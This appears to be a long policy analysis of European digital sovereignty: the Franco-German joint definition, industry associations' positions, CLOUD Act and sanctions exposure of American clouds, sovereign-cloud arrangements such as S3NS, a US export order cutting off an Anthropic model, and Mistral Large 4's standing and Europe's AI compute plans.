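Cigref's position is more reasonable than he makes it sound. A carmaker's managers have to answer for the cost and quality of its software, and they can't fix a national weakness at their shareholders' expense. Cigref does not defend dependence either. In the appeal published by Agence Europe before the Berlin summit, Cigref and three similar associations asked for a "clear and assertive European preference" in public procurement and said this was not protectionism. They wanted tax measures and other incentives to encourage private companies to do the same. They also called on France and Germany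 to agree on a shared definition of digital sovereignty. The two governments then did so, though evidently not in the way Cigref had hoped.

### Requirements instead of origin

Suppose the town hall can choose between a European company that stores letters in a format nobody else can read and an American one that encrypts them with the town hall's own key and lets it leave at a month's notice. A rule based on origin would select the European company, while one based on security and the ability to leave would select the American one, and eco thinks the town hall should be free to choose the American company.

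Responding to the Commission's proposal on 3 June, eco (2026) said criteria should be transparent, proportionate and technically verifiable. Its managing director, Alexander Rabe, defined digital sovereignty as the ability to make "free, informed and secure choices" and rejected "politically motivated whitelists" of acceptable countries. A government might add a country to such a list to get a trade deal, or remove it after an unrelated dispute, even though the security of that country's cloud services hasn't changed.

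Two weeks later eco called the joint paper an "important and fundamentally sound" contribution. It was pleased that the governments do not treat sovereignty as isolation, and it asked for faster permits, cheaper energy and more data center capacity. It did not mention the headquarters criterion directly. Because the criterion exempts trusted partners, eco could approve of the paper without accepting a blanket ban. But the exemption would still require someone to decide which countries are trusted, which would produce something much like a whitelist.

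Bitkom, the German digital industry association with more than 2,300 member companies, takes a slightly different position. In *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität*, a presentation to the Munich chamber of commerce (Zensus, 2026), it defines a sovereign country as one that has substantial abilities of its own in key technologies, can decide for itself which foreign countries it buys from, and does not depend one-sidedly on particular foreign sources. The origin of products therefore matters, because a country that bought everything from the United States would not be sovereign even if every product were excellent. Commenting on the Commission's package, Bitkom (2026) added that a sovereign buyer must not be open to blackmail, but it opposed new hurdles and said that companies were asking for less complexity rather than more money.

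CCIA Europe, an association that represents many of the American companies with the most to lose, was blunter and called the Commission's proposal discriminatory and protectionist. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), it argued that customers would have fewer products to choose from and that weaker European suppliers would get an artificially reserved share of demand. It also warned that the rules could spread from public offices to private banks and energy companies. It asked lawmakers to replace exclusions based on origin with "verifiable technical security criteria", much as eco had.

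The proposal allows the Commission to approve foreign countries, but CCIA Europe says that no major technology-producing nation meets the conditions today, "including the European Union itself". If so, the exception would have little practical effect.

A letter of 8 June may be more awkward for the two governments. In CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026), associations from Australia, Canada and Japan joined CCIA Europe in objecting to rules based on a supplier's headquarters, ownership or exposure to foreign law. They expected such rules to raise costs, reduce choice and hurt European companies that want to grow abroad. The letter went to the EU's digital ministers, including Wildberger and Le Hénanff. Australia, Canada and Japan are democracies with close ties to Europe, and almost anyone listing trusted partners would name them among the first. Nine days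 later, the two governments promised to keep working with trusted partners but still did not name any.

The economic objection is that full independence is expensive and may be impossible. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, wrote in a brief on the Commission's proposal that insulation from the outside world is "not realistically available" for the cloud and AI services that matter most. The Commission estimates that only about 10% of public-sector uses would need its highest levels of assurance, but ICLE expects that share to grow and the pressure to spread to private markets. This is plausible because officials may spend more on a higher level than they need to avoid being blamed for a leak.

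Other countries could also retaliate. In a US Chamber of Commerce commentary, Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026) called the Commission's package the "most consequential step" yet in Europe's digital agenda. If Washington responded by excluding European software from American public contracts, SAP would have much more to lose than a small European cloud company that sells only at home.

This whole camp faces the problem that a supplier can meet every technical requirement on the day of purchase and receive an order from its government the next day. Fable 5 might have passed many security tests on 11 June. The usual answer is to make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. When the EU's telecommunications ministers met on 9 June, Sweden's Erik Slottner responded to worries about a "kill switch" by asking for better data portability, so that customers are not locked into one system. This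 helps if customers can move to another system of similar quality.

CNLL's members sell European open-source software and many of CCIA Europe's members sell American cloud services, so each association favors the rule that would increase its members' sales. This is a good reason to check their predictions about cost and quality, though it doesn't make either of them wrong.

### The governments' compromise

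France and Germany chose to prefer European suppliers, admit trusted partners under conditions, and apply stricter requirements as the risk rises. The case for this approach over simpler rules is that banning American technology would make even unimportant purchases more expensive, while a hospital that ignored its supplier's home country might find out too late that a foreign government could interrupt its service.

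It also has a political advantage. According to BMDS, Wildberger wants as many member states as possible to support the definition, and several would probably have refused a stricter text. At the ministers' meeting, Slottner said that Sweden would not break off relations with the United States, and Spain's minister, Óscar López, wanted a balance between market freedom and sovereignty. Poland's deputy minister, however, asked for all countries to apply the same standards, which is harder under a scheme that lets each buyer set the weights.

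Le Monde Informatique notes that France and Germany had no shared idea of digital sovereignty before the joint definition, and describes the text as sparing the sensibilities of both. The French state has traditionally played a large part in building industries, as it tried to do with the Plan Calcul in the 1960s. Germany has traditionally relied more on competition and open trade, which suits its export-heavy economy.

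Both traditions appeared at the meeting on 9 June, eight days before the joint paper came out. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States say Tech Sovereignty Package is “moving in the right direction”*, Wildberger called the two countries "perfectly aligned" but said market shares "are won; they cannot simply be decreed". He cited two of Germany's largest cloud contracts, which went to European consortia because, he said, they were the most competitive on all criteria. Le Hénanff wanted "to go further", with public procurement incentives to guarantee a European preference, and a common fund to finance "European champions".

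Wildberger's example doesn't settle the argument. If European bidders can win the largest contracts on merit, perhaps they need no preference. But "all criteria" may have included sovereignty, in which case the government's choice of criteria already favored them.

The industry associations differ in a similar way. Before the Berlin summit, Bitkom and its French counterpart, Numeum, jointly called for Europe to depend less on digital imports. But in *Europe does not want to be the technological vassal*, Numeum asks for a European preference in public and even private purchasing wherever good enough products exist, while Bitkom emphasizes free choice.

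The governments have not published drafts of the joint paper, so the next table is inferred from what the two sides argued elsewhere. Outside reporting supports the inference only for the clause on trusted partners, which Le Monde Informatique calls a concession to the German approach.

| Subject | Wording closer to the French position | Wording closer to the German position |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Use of providers whose top holding company is based in the EU | Providers from trusted partner states also allowed, under "risk-based conditions" |
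| Public purchasing | A toolbox for "strategic public procurement" | "an open and competitive market approach" |
| Money | "strategic state investment" | No "additional expenditures from public budget" |
| Infrastructure | Reliance mainly on "solutions from EU Member States" | Support through "cooperation with trusted international partners" |
| Trade | Protection against "security-relevant third-country takeover" | Respect for free trade agreements |

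In most rows, the outcome is a French aim with a German condition attached. France's biggest loss was probably on funding, because Le Hénanff had asked for a common fund and the governments then ruled out any new spending through the joint paper. France also did not get the term "European preference" into the English text, although Fermigier finds the idea there. Germany lost less, but its government signed a text that makes the location of a company's headquarters a criterion of sovereignty.

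The two countries disagreed less about open source. According to heise online, parts of the German Chancellery already use openDesk, which is related to France's La Suite numérique, and Merz called it a good example of cooperation.

The national contrast also has exceptions. S3NS and Bleu are French companies built around American technology. In Germany, a Bundesbank board member, the head of the federal office for IT security and the digital minister of the state of Hesse proposed an "AI Airbus", which sounds closer to the French approach. *Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe* (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus) proposes that two to four countries each contribute an experienced company and seed money. The EU would pay the resulting firm to develop a large language model, and the firm would get special status in public procurement.

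The same three officials want public institutions to have EU-wide framework contracts with European cloud providers and with two or three American ones. They rate each measure from 1 to 5 for its effect on digital sovereignty. The European contracts get a 5 and the American ones a 4, a rating that would surprise CNLL. The officials don't explain the ratings, but one possible reason is that thousands of public offices could negotiate better terms through a single contract than each could alone.

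### The dispute over sovereign clouds from the United States

The governments' compromise became more controversial in the autumn. On 1 November, the eve of Germany's annual digital summit, Wildberger said in a television interview that some American providers now build sovereign solutions that no data would leave. The next day Markus Beckedahl, a German writer on digital rights, accused the minister of falling for sovereignty washing (Beckedahl 2026, *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung*). He argued that a German subsidiary with German staff and a German data center is still part of the same American group.

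Beckedahl doubts that such a structure keeps data safe from American authorities, but he thinks data are only part of the problem. A customer who gets updates and licenses from the United States can lose them, and he cites the shutdown of Anthropic's models as proof. He also asks how firmly the EU would enforce its Digital Markets Act against Amazon and Microsoft if its own administrations ran on their infrastructure. By his account, the German federal government already pays Microsoft almost half a billion euros a year for licenses alone, and money spent on an American sovereign cloud cannot be used to build an alternative.

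He compares these clouds to light cigarettes, which feel more sensible but are just as addictive. Four days earlier, in Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), he mocked the idea that Germany would be safe if American companies built enough data centers there to tie the two countries closely together.

Defenders of that idea could reply that an American company with billions of euros invested in Germany has a strong reason to lobby against a cut-off. This is true, but Anthropic disagreed with the US order and still obeyed it within hours. Wildberger has kept to his general position. FinanzNachrichten's *Wildberger* (2026), published on the same day as Beckedahl's reply, reports that he wants more digital sovereignty but warns against closing Europe off from international partners.

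Beckedahl's most practical proposal is to give every transitional solution an exit date, as he says France does. This would fit the joint paper quite well. It already includes "exit concepts" in 3.5 but sets no deadlines, so a hospital could have an exit plan and still use an American sovereign cloud for ten years.

### Whose partners?

The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Greens, also questions the idea of trusted partners. Its *Digitale Außenpolitik* (2026) calls for alliances with middle powers and countries in the Global South to develop common standards for sovereignty and resilience. In the joint paper, trusted partners are mostly countries that Europeans may buy from or do research with. The foundation would also have them help write the rules, which might make them more willing to accept them.

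Aline Blankertz of the SINE Foundation writes in *Digitale Souveränität* (2026) that the EU's sovereignty projects copy Donald Trump's logic of the right of the strongest and even deepen dependencies. She wants solidarity and "collective self-determination", with technology that serves the common good. On this view, replacing an American cloud giant with a European one might change very little for the residents whose letters it stores. CNLL would probably answer that open-source code at least gives them, or their town hall, a way to leave.

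### Gaia-X and common rules

Gaia-X, an association that grew out of a Franco-German initiative, takes a different middle position. It promotes federated systems rather than running its own cloud. In these systems, separate providers control their own services but follow common rules, so customers can combine services and move between them. The town hall could then store its letters with a provider in Lyon, run the summarizing program with another in Cologne, and check both providers' claims in the same way.

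In its statement on the joint paper, Gaia-X wrote that sovereignty is "not only about ownership" but also about keeping control, portability, transparency and trust. It welcomed the emphasis on open standards, migration paths and several suppliers, and approved of how the governments adjust requirements to the sensitivity of each use. It also said its own trust framework could already be used to carry out parts of the paper.

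Gaia-X's position is closer to eco's than to CNLL's, because a foreign provider could in principle follow the common rules. But eco mostly wants individual customers to be able to choose freely, while Gaia-X wants shared institutions that make the choice easier. Gaia-X also agrees with the governments that Europe must remain able to enforce its own rules. American cloud companies have joined Gaia-X, which its supporters can present as openness and CNLL's allies can present as a reason for suspicion.

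Common rules would reduce lock-in, but they can't create a second supplier of equal quality. If ten small European providers all followed Gaia-X's rules but their models were worse than Fable 5, the town hall could switch easily among them but would still lack an equal replacement.

### Where the views part

The most consequential disagreement is over whether a supplier's origin determines who controls its service. CNLL and Beckedahl think it largely does, because a government can exert power over a company through its owner. CCIA Europe and eco consider origin a poor substitute for checking what the supplier can do and what the customer can prevent. The governments treat it as one of several criteria. The disagreement is partly about facts, namely how far foreign laws reach and whether encryption or a separate local operator can block their effect.

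Opinions also differ on whether European research can replace access to foreign models. The EuroStack entrepreneur thinks Europe already has the skills and mainly lacks customers, while ICLE thinks Europe cannot insulate itself for the most important AI services. The governments want European leadership in research but also want Europeans to "retain access to state-of-the-art digital solutions". Köhler-Geib and colleagues similarly combine the two, proposing a European AI platform that would offer major commercial models as well as open-source ones. The DFKI–Inria center matters a great deal if research can supply good replacements, but otherwise Europe's terms with American developers matter more.

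Finally, they disagree about whether the criteria should bind anyone. Fermigier calls the joint paper "doctrine, not an instrument" and wants firm obligations, including on open source. Wildberger wants to write the definition into future EU legislation, although the text he agreed to is voluntary. eco accepts common European criteria as long as they don't exclude suppliers by origin, and CCIA Europe wants full legislative scrutiny before any obligations apply to private companies. Cigref and its allies want the state to commit itself to buying European and to offer incentives to everyone else, which suits private buyers because it would not bind them.

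## Does a provider's home country decide who has control?

A foreign state may be able to read the data held by a digital service in Europe, cut off the service, or block its updates and new versions. These three powers work differently, so a safeguard against one can be useless against another, though people often discuss them as a single danger.

Vincent Strubel, the head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on 30 April 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026), he told the deputies that foreign data laws and export controls were already in use against France. He also said that dividing suppliers into European and non-European is not always the most useful test.

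### Reading the data

The best-known law on access to data is the US CLOUD Act of March 2018. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting an American warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains that the act lets American authorities demand data from any company under US jurisdiction, even if the data are stored abroad. To get the content of emails or files, investigators normally have to convince a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. The provider can object, for example because disclosure would break another country's law. If the court rejects the objection, the provider has to hand over the data.

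Storing data in Europe does not protect it from the CLOUD Act. Providers advertise European storage because it can still help with privacy rules and make a service faster.

Microsoft France confirmed the legal position on 10 June 2025, when a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two of its managers. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. Senators asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, he conceded that he could not. ActuIA gives the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

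Critics of American clouds have cited this testimony ever since. It is good evidence of what Microsoft would have to do, but not that Microsoft had handed over any French data. On 13 May 2026 the president of Microsoft France, Corine de Bilbao, told the National Assembly's inquiry, also under oath, that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. Among private companies, she knew of one case in three years. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records her testimony and that of Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The AWS representative said AWS had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.

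The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether the companies would be legally required to comply after exhausting every appeal. Microsoft and AWS talked about their safeguards and their record instead of answering, which Chatelain took as a yes. Google's representative said his company obeys judges in every country where it operates.

Outsiders cannot fully check the companies' figures because some requests come under another American law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and are secret. Google's representative said the company could publish only broad ranges for these requests, such as 0 to 500. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, said that if the companies were right, the CLOUD Act and FISA would apparently serve no purpose.

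American investigators are unlikely to want the town hall's letters about garbage collection, but a ministry preparing trade talks with Washington has more reason to worry. French senators made a similar distinction in their work on a bill about cloud hosting. The Sénat report on the bill describes foreign providers as a risk to the sovereignty of hosted data, but the committee narrowed the bill's scope, partly because some local authorities would have had technical and financial trouble complying.

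### Keys that the customer holds

De Bilbao said Microsoft could not supply readable data if the customer kept the encryption keys in its own vault. Two weeks earlier, Strubel had called this argument insufficient because a service that processes the data also needs the key in the cloud, where the provider could access it.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, which the cloud operator is not supposed to be able to read. Microsoft and AWS both rely on this kind of technology, and AWS said its version, Nitro, prevents its own staff from accessing customers' data. Strubel thinks confidential computing is not yet reliable or widely applicable enough to remove the need to trust the provider. He runs the agency that certifies such systems and doesn't sell cloud services, so his judgment should probably count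 for more than the providers'.

Strubel also said flatly that encryption does not protect against the CLOUD Act. That claim is too strong for a backup that the town hall encrypts on its own computers before uploading. However, no form of encryption keeps a service running if the provider switches it off.

### Cutting off a person or a court

The US government can order a cut-off mainly through sanctions or export controls. American companies generally may not provide services to people or organizations on a sanctions list. Export controls let the government require a license before a company supplies a technology product to certain foreigners. Some of these rules also cover goods made abroad with American technology, so a European company can come under them without having an American owner.

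The most famous case concerns Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. President Trump imposed sanctions on him by executive order on 6 February 2025 (Justice Info, 2026). Three months later, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The AP attributed this to court staff, in a passage reposted by De Martin (2025) in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*.

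heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied the company had stopped or suspended services to the ICC. Smith was referring to services to the court, while the Associated Press had written about Khan's mailbox, so they could both be accurate. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), Microsoft's Hugh Milward told British MPs in February 2026 that the ICC itself had decided to end Khan's access, and that Microsoft had worked with the court throughout.

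Lawfare fairly calls the case an "ambiguous precedent", since nobody has established publicly who disabled the account. But whoever did it was responding to an American sanction, and Khan lost his email either way. For the court, a provider that pressures it to remove a user is little better than one that removes the user itself.

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the ICC who is also under US sanctions, is a clearer example. A deputy at the May hearing said Guillou had lost his means of payment. When Latombe asked whether Guillou could open a Gmail account, even as a private person, Google's representative confirmed that he could not. The number of data centers Google has in Europe makes no difference, because the sanctions apply to Guillou personally.

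The ICC has since turned to openDesk, the German office software, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, a summary of the French inquiry's final report.

### A European subsidiary

American providers have responded with "sovereign clouds". The largest in Germany is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, an isolated €7.8 billion project that Le Monde Informatique mentioned in connection with the joint paper. AWS launched it in January 2026 with more than 100 services, and European staff handle data center access, support and daily operations.

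AWS told the inquiry that the cloud has its own copy of the source code and could keep running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. This is an improvement over an ordinary American cloud with servers in Frankfurt, because technicians in Germany would have what they need to keep it running.

A US government order would pose a different problem from a broken connection. It could require the American parent company to stop the service or obtain data through its German subsidiary. European managers might refuse because of their duties under European law, and the parent might have no technical means of forcing them. The arrangement was built for this situation, but no public case has tested it, so a buyer has to decide how far to trust it.

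AWS also promises customers twelve months' notice before it ends any of the services. That helps if AWS ends a service for commercial reasons, but a contract between AWS and a German hospital doesn't bind the US government. Anthropic had a few hours to comply with the order of 12 June, regardless of what it had promised its customers.

AWS cited a February study by the Dutch justice ministry, which found that events that could interrupt the new cloud were improbable. The AWS representative added that this did not mean they would never happen. Microsoft's De Bilbao went further, calling a cut-off extremely unlikely and saying it would be suicidal for a company with so much invested in Europe. That is a good reason to think Microsoft would not want one. She also pointed out that Microsoft is not the American government, but critics worry that the government could impose a cut-off against the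 company's wishes.

### American technology with a European operator

The French approach allows foreign technology, such as American software, if a European provider runs and controls it. SecNumCloud, ANSSI's standard for sensitive cloud services, has about 1,200 checkpoints covering technical security and the provider's nationality, capital and governance.

S3NS, the Thales and Google venture in one of the Commission's winning groups, received ANSSI's qualification for its service in December 2025. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) attests that the service offers protection from non-European law. The qualification is valid for three years and covers computing infrastructure and platforms for running software, but not ready-made applications such as an office suite. Google told the inquiry that it has only an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto, and that preparing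 the service took five years.

According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, Google supplies the technology, while S3NS operates the cloud and its data centers, controls who can access data, and can examine the source code. Strubel says suppliers in this position have no access to the data and no part in daily operations, so they cannot interrupt the service. Bleu, the similar venture built on Microsoft's technology, was still waiting for its qualification in May.

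A text published by the Assemblée nationale criticizes both companies for appearing French while depending on American technology. Strubel said that every SecNumCloud service uses some non-European technology, including those not called hybrid. He thinks who operates the system matters more than where each component comes from.

He is persuasive about access to data and a sudden cut-off, but the critics have a point about updates.

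### Blocking updates

A cloud provider receives updates every day for its operating systems, databases and hundreds of other programs. Many of these updates repair security flaws. Strubel said that about 50,000 new flaws become public each year and that attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication.

If the US government stopped Google from supplying updates, S3NS would still be running the next day, but it would become less secure as new flaws appeared. When Chatelain asked how long a service could last without updates, Strubel gave no number but said that security deteriorates quickly in any cloud. He admitted that nobody has a solution to a general loss of American or Chinese technology. Services at the Commission's SEAL-2 level, which the group including S3NS reached, are in roughly the same situation.

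An operator can at least inspect the updates it gets. French engineers at S3NS can read and test each one before installing it, which makes it harder to slip in something harmful, though they can't find every flaw. Strubel noted with some irony that S3NS checks Google's updates much more closely than the government checks Microsoft's, which ordinary government computers install almost automatically.

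Self-hosted software offers the most independence. If the town hall runs openDesk on its own machines, no cloud provider can hand over its letters or close its account. The code is open, so European programmers could keep maintaining it even if American contributors left. Someone would have to pay them, though, and the town hall's two IT specialists would have to install every patch on time. For many small offices, hackers are a more likely threat than the US government, and a good cloud provider might protect them better than their own staff could.

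Proprietary software can also run on the customer's own machines. Google sells a version of its cloud that has no connection to Google, so nobody can disconnect it, as the company's representative joked. Microsoft offers a similar product, Azure Local. Milward told the MPs that it can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload", which is a more modest claim than "sovereign". Only Google and Microsoft can write updates for their respective products.

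### What the US order adds

The order against Anthropic was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig. The French inquiry had spent months discussing a hypothetical kill switch. Its report, adopted on 8 July, treated the order as a real kill switch, according to Theatrum Belli.

The order applied by the user's nationality, so Anthropic would have had to suspend a German user's access even if Fable 5 had been running in Amazon's German cloud, with German staff and perfect encryption. An American colleague in the same office could legally have continued to use it.

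Strubel said that a trusted European company can operate foreign cloud technology, but a 5G supplier has to work directly on the mobile network, so France has to exclude some suppliers altogether. Access to a closed AI model is more like 5G, because the developer keeps the weights and controls who may use them. As long as it does, the developer's home country has nearly all the power over the service.

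If a European operator had held its own copy of Fable 5, Anthropic could not have switched that copy off. But using the model might still have violated American export rules, and an operator that needs American chips or sells to American customers might have stopped using it voluntarily.

With an open-weight model, the US government could have made the developer take the file off its website, but it could not have removed copies that people had already downloaded.

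Those copies would still become outdated. An old version of ordinary software is mainly a security problem, but an old AI model also falls behind newer ones, sometimes within months. Strubel added that engineers can't fix an AI model with a simple patch, as they would other software, because changing its behavior requires more training. Users who download a model can therefore keep it, but the developer and its government can still withhold better ones.

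### European companies depend on America too

A common reply is that European providers also need American chips and software. SKEMA Publika's *Souveraineté technologique et cyber* (2026) points out that this dependence is often invisible because it lies in the layers between the application and the hardware, such as operating systems, monitoring tools and digital identity services. An organization can keep its data in Europe and control every login yet know little about the updates its tools receive.

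Even standard examples of European strength, such as SAP, have these connections. Google told the inquiry that the German software company uses S3NS, a French cloud built with Google's technology. Strubel complained that buyers can trace a sausage back to the pig but can't do the same with software. He said neither the French state nor French companies have a complete map of the software they use.

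This reply is correct, but suppliers still differ. Nvidia cannot normally read a hospital's files just because it made the processor, and a chip already in a European data center doesn't stop working when Washington bans exports. The ban would stop new deliveries and perhaps software updates. The data center would have months or years to adapt, whereas users of Fable 5 had only one evening. A provider that rents its servers from Amazon is much more exposed, since Amazon could lose the right to serve it at any time.

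Having headquarters in Europe does not fully protect a provider from foreign courts. If it has a subsidiary in the United States, it may come under American jurisdiction for at least some of its data.

### What the headquarters criterion covers

The safeguards compare roughly as follows, assuming that someone competent runs the system in each case.

| Arrangement | Reading data | Cutting off service | Blocking updates |
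|---|---|---|---|
| American provider, data in Europe | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Same provider, customer holds the keys | Stored data protected, data in use mostly not | Exposed | Exposed |
| European subsidiary of an American group | Depends on barriers nobody has tested | Safer, but the parent could receive an order | Has a copy of the code, which would age |
| American technology, European operator | Well protected | Well protected | Exposed |
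| Self-hosted open-source software | Well protected | Well protected | Others can maintain the code |

The joint paper's headquarters criterion addresses the first two powers but does little about updates. A government can put pressure on a company most easily at its headquarters, so checking where the top holding company is located is reasonable. The criterion separates the AWS cloud from S3NS, which Thales controls, even though both use American technology on European soil.

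A provider's home country is a poor test of control when a European company runs everything on Amazon's servers, because the US government could still reach its customers' data, service and updates through Amazon. The buyer would have to notice this from the separate disclosures in 3.1. For updates, the exit plans and multiple suppliers in 3.5 are more useful than knowing where the provider is headquartered.

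The exception for trusted partner states is also a weakness. Strubel argued that France should consider what a foreign state is able to do, whatever its current intentions, because some technology choices last 20 or 30 years and nobody can guarantee that today's alliances will last that long. A country could meet every condition in the joint paper when a hospital signs a contract and have a very different government before the contract expires.

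eco would prefer to judge providers by security, transparency and the customer's ability to leave. SecNumCloud suggests that this is less of an alternative to rules on origin than it sounds, since ANSSI checks nationality alongside hundreds of technical requirements. Strubel does object to using a score for this purpose. Protection from extraterritorial law is a yes-or-no matter, he said, and a provider can get a good overall score while remaining fully exposed. He was talking about scoring schemes such as the Commission's, but his objection also applies to the joint paper's rule on offsetting.

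## Can the center reduce Europe's dependence on American models?

Losing access to an American model does less harm if a good replacement is ready. In late 2026 the strongest public models all come from American companies, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Europe's best is Mistral Large 4, which Mistral launched as a preview on 6 October and released with open weights on 29 October.

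### Where Mistral stands

The preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on an index that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compiles from many tests. It was the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, but open models from four Chinese companies scored higher, according to Downing's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026). It ranked 64th of 225 models, according to the Taiwanese news report *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (蕃新聞, 2026).

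Three weeks later the score fell to 25 because Artificial Analysis had changed the index. In the new version, 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), from a French news site where AI agents write the articles, reports that twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Developers can tune a model to public tests, sometimes without meaning to, so the new score is probably fairer. The gap between the best closed model and the best model with published weights grew from 12 points to 26, so the Chinese models were also further behind than they had seemed.

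Large 4 scored 25 against 58, but how much less useful it is depends on the task. Either model could summarize residents' letters for the town hall. The gap matters more to a company that wants a model to work on a large program for hours without help.

The open-weights version had three more weeks of training than the preview. Mistral reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, rose from 28% to 41%, and that it roughly tied with the leading Chinese open model, GLM-5.3, on a broader coding index. In blind comparisons, graders preferred Mistral's code over GLM-5.3's in 64% of cases, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code over Mistral's in 78%. The second result is more convincing because Mistral had much less reason to publish it.

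LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) similarly placed the preview close to the Chinese open models and well behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### What a frontier model needs

Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) in its own European data centers. Training took about two months, according to 蕃新聞. Running 3,800 GPUs around the clock for 60 days adds up to roughly 5.5 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of €4 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost about €22 million, nearly as much as France and Germany spent on all 29 projects in their joint research calls.

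Besides the training run, a developer pays for failed experiments, data, salaries and the machines that run the model for customers. Mistral could afford these costs because it had just raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026).

That money paid for a model some way behind the frontier. American developers rarely publish the cost of a single model, but their building plans indicate the scale. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion over four years. OpenAI and Anthropic also employ thousands of people each, including engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks. DFKI and Inria have thousands of people between them, but they are spread over hundreds of projects, few of which need comparable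 skill.

Europe's public computers are better than this comparison suggests. The German supercomputer JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If they were as fast as Mistral's, JUPITER could repeat the training of Large 4 in about ten days. They are a generation older, so it would take longer, but the machine is big enough. But climate researchers, physicists and many others share JUPITER, and they would object to losing it for a month. Users of France's counterpart, Alice Recoque, will have to share it in the same way.

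The EU is trying to add computing capacity specifically for AI. By late 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", which give startups and researchers access to supercomputers and help using them. The next step is to build gigafactories, much larger sites that the Commission originally said would have around 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU opened a call for seven of them on 30 July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

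These sites will take time. LUMI-AI, a €387.8 million supercomputer planned for Finland, went out to tender in May 2025 and should be ready in the second half of 2027, according to *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal* (Hart, 2026). A gigafactory that took as long from the start of its call would open in late 2028 at the earliest. LUMI-AI will also run on processors from AMD, an American company, and Alice Recoque is designed to use them too. More European computing capacity therefore reduces dependence on American models and clouds, but not on American chips.

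### A different laboratory for frontier research

France and Germany have already chosen a different institution for their most ambitious AI research. On 2 December, they launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory, with five other EU countries and the European Commission. It looks very much like the European Frontier AI initiative that the two governments promised in July, with a new name and more members.

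Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, gives a starting budget of more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of seed money over five years. They include AMD and Schwarz Digits, the German company behind the cloud provider STACKIT. The member countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. On chips like Mistral's, that would be enough for about 18 training runs the size of Large 4's a year.

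EFAI is no quick replacement for Fable 5 either. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as its expected start. The founders want to go "beyond large language models" and find the next generation of AI. This might let Europe avoid competing on large language models, where it is losing, but it might also produce nothing useful for years.

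The founders describe this research as too long-term for venture capital alone and "far too demanding in computing power and engineering scale for academic labs". DFKI and Inria, though not universities, are much more like academic labs than like Anthropic, so the founders cannot have expected the DFKI–Inria center to train a frontier model.

### What companies asked for

Many companies want something other than a frontier model. Fraunhofer, Inria and IMT's *French-German Executive’s Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence for Industry* (2026) collects the results of workshops they held in 2025 with more than 100 industry representatives from both countries. Fraunhofer is a large German applied research organization, and IMT is a group of French engineering schools. The workshops took place well before the US order, so the companies' requests reflect everyday problems rather than alarm about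 a cut-off.

Manufacturers wanted language models for their own industries. They found that general-purpose models often add little in a factory because they lack information about its machines, procedures and past breakdowns. They also reported that some companies still keep much of their information in spreadsheets, and that small firms find AI hard to buy and expensive to connect to their existing systems. Access to Fable 5 would make little difference to a company in this position.

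Energy companies similarly complained that general models are too imprecise and can produce physically impossible answers. They proposed a joint program to build knowledge of power grids into the models. In health care, many promising programs never get from the laboratory to patients. Participants suggested permanent teams that would work with hospitals to build, test and introduce such programs in months instead of years.

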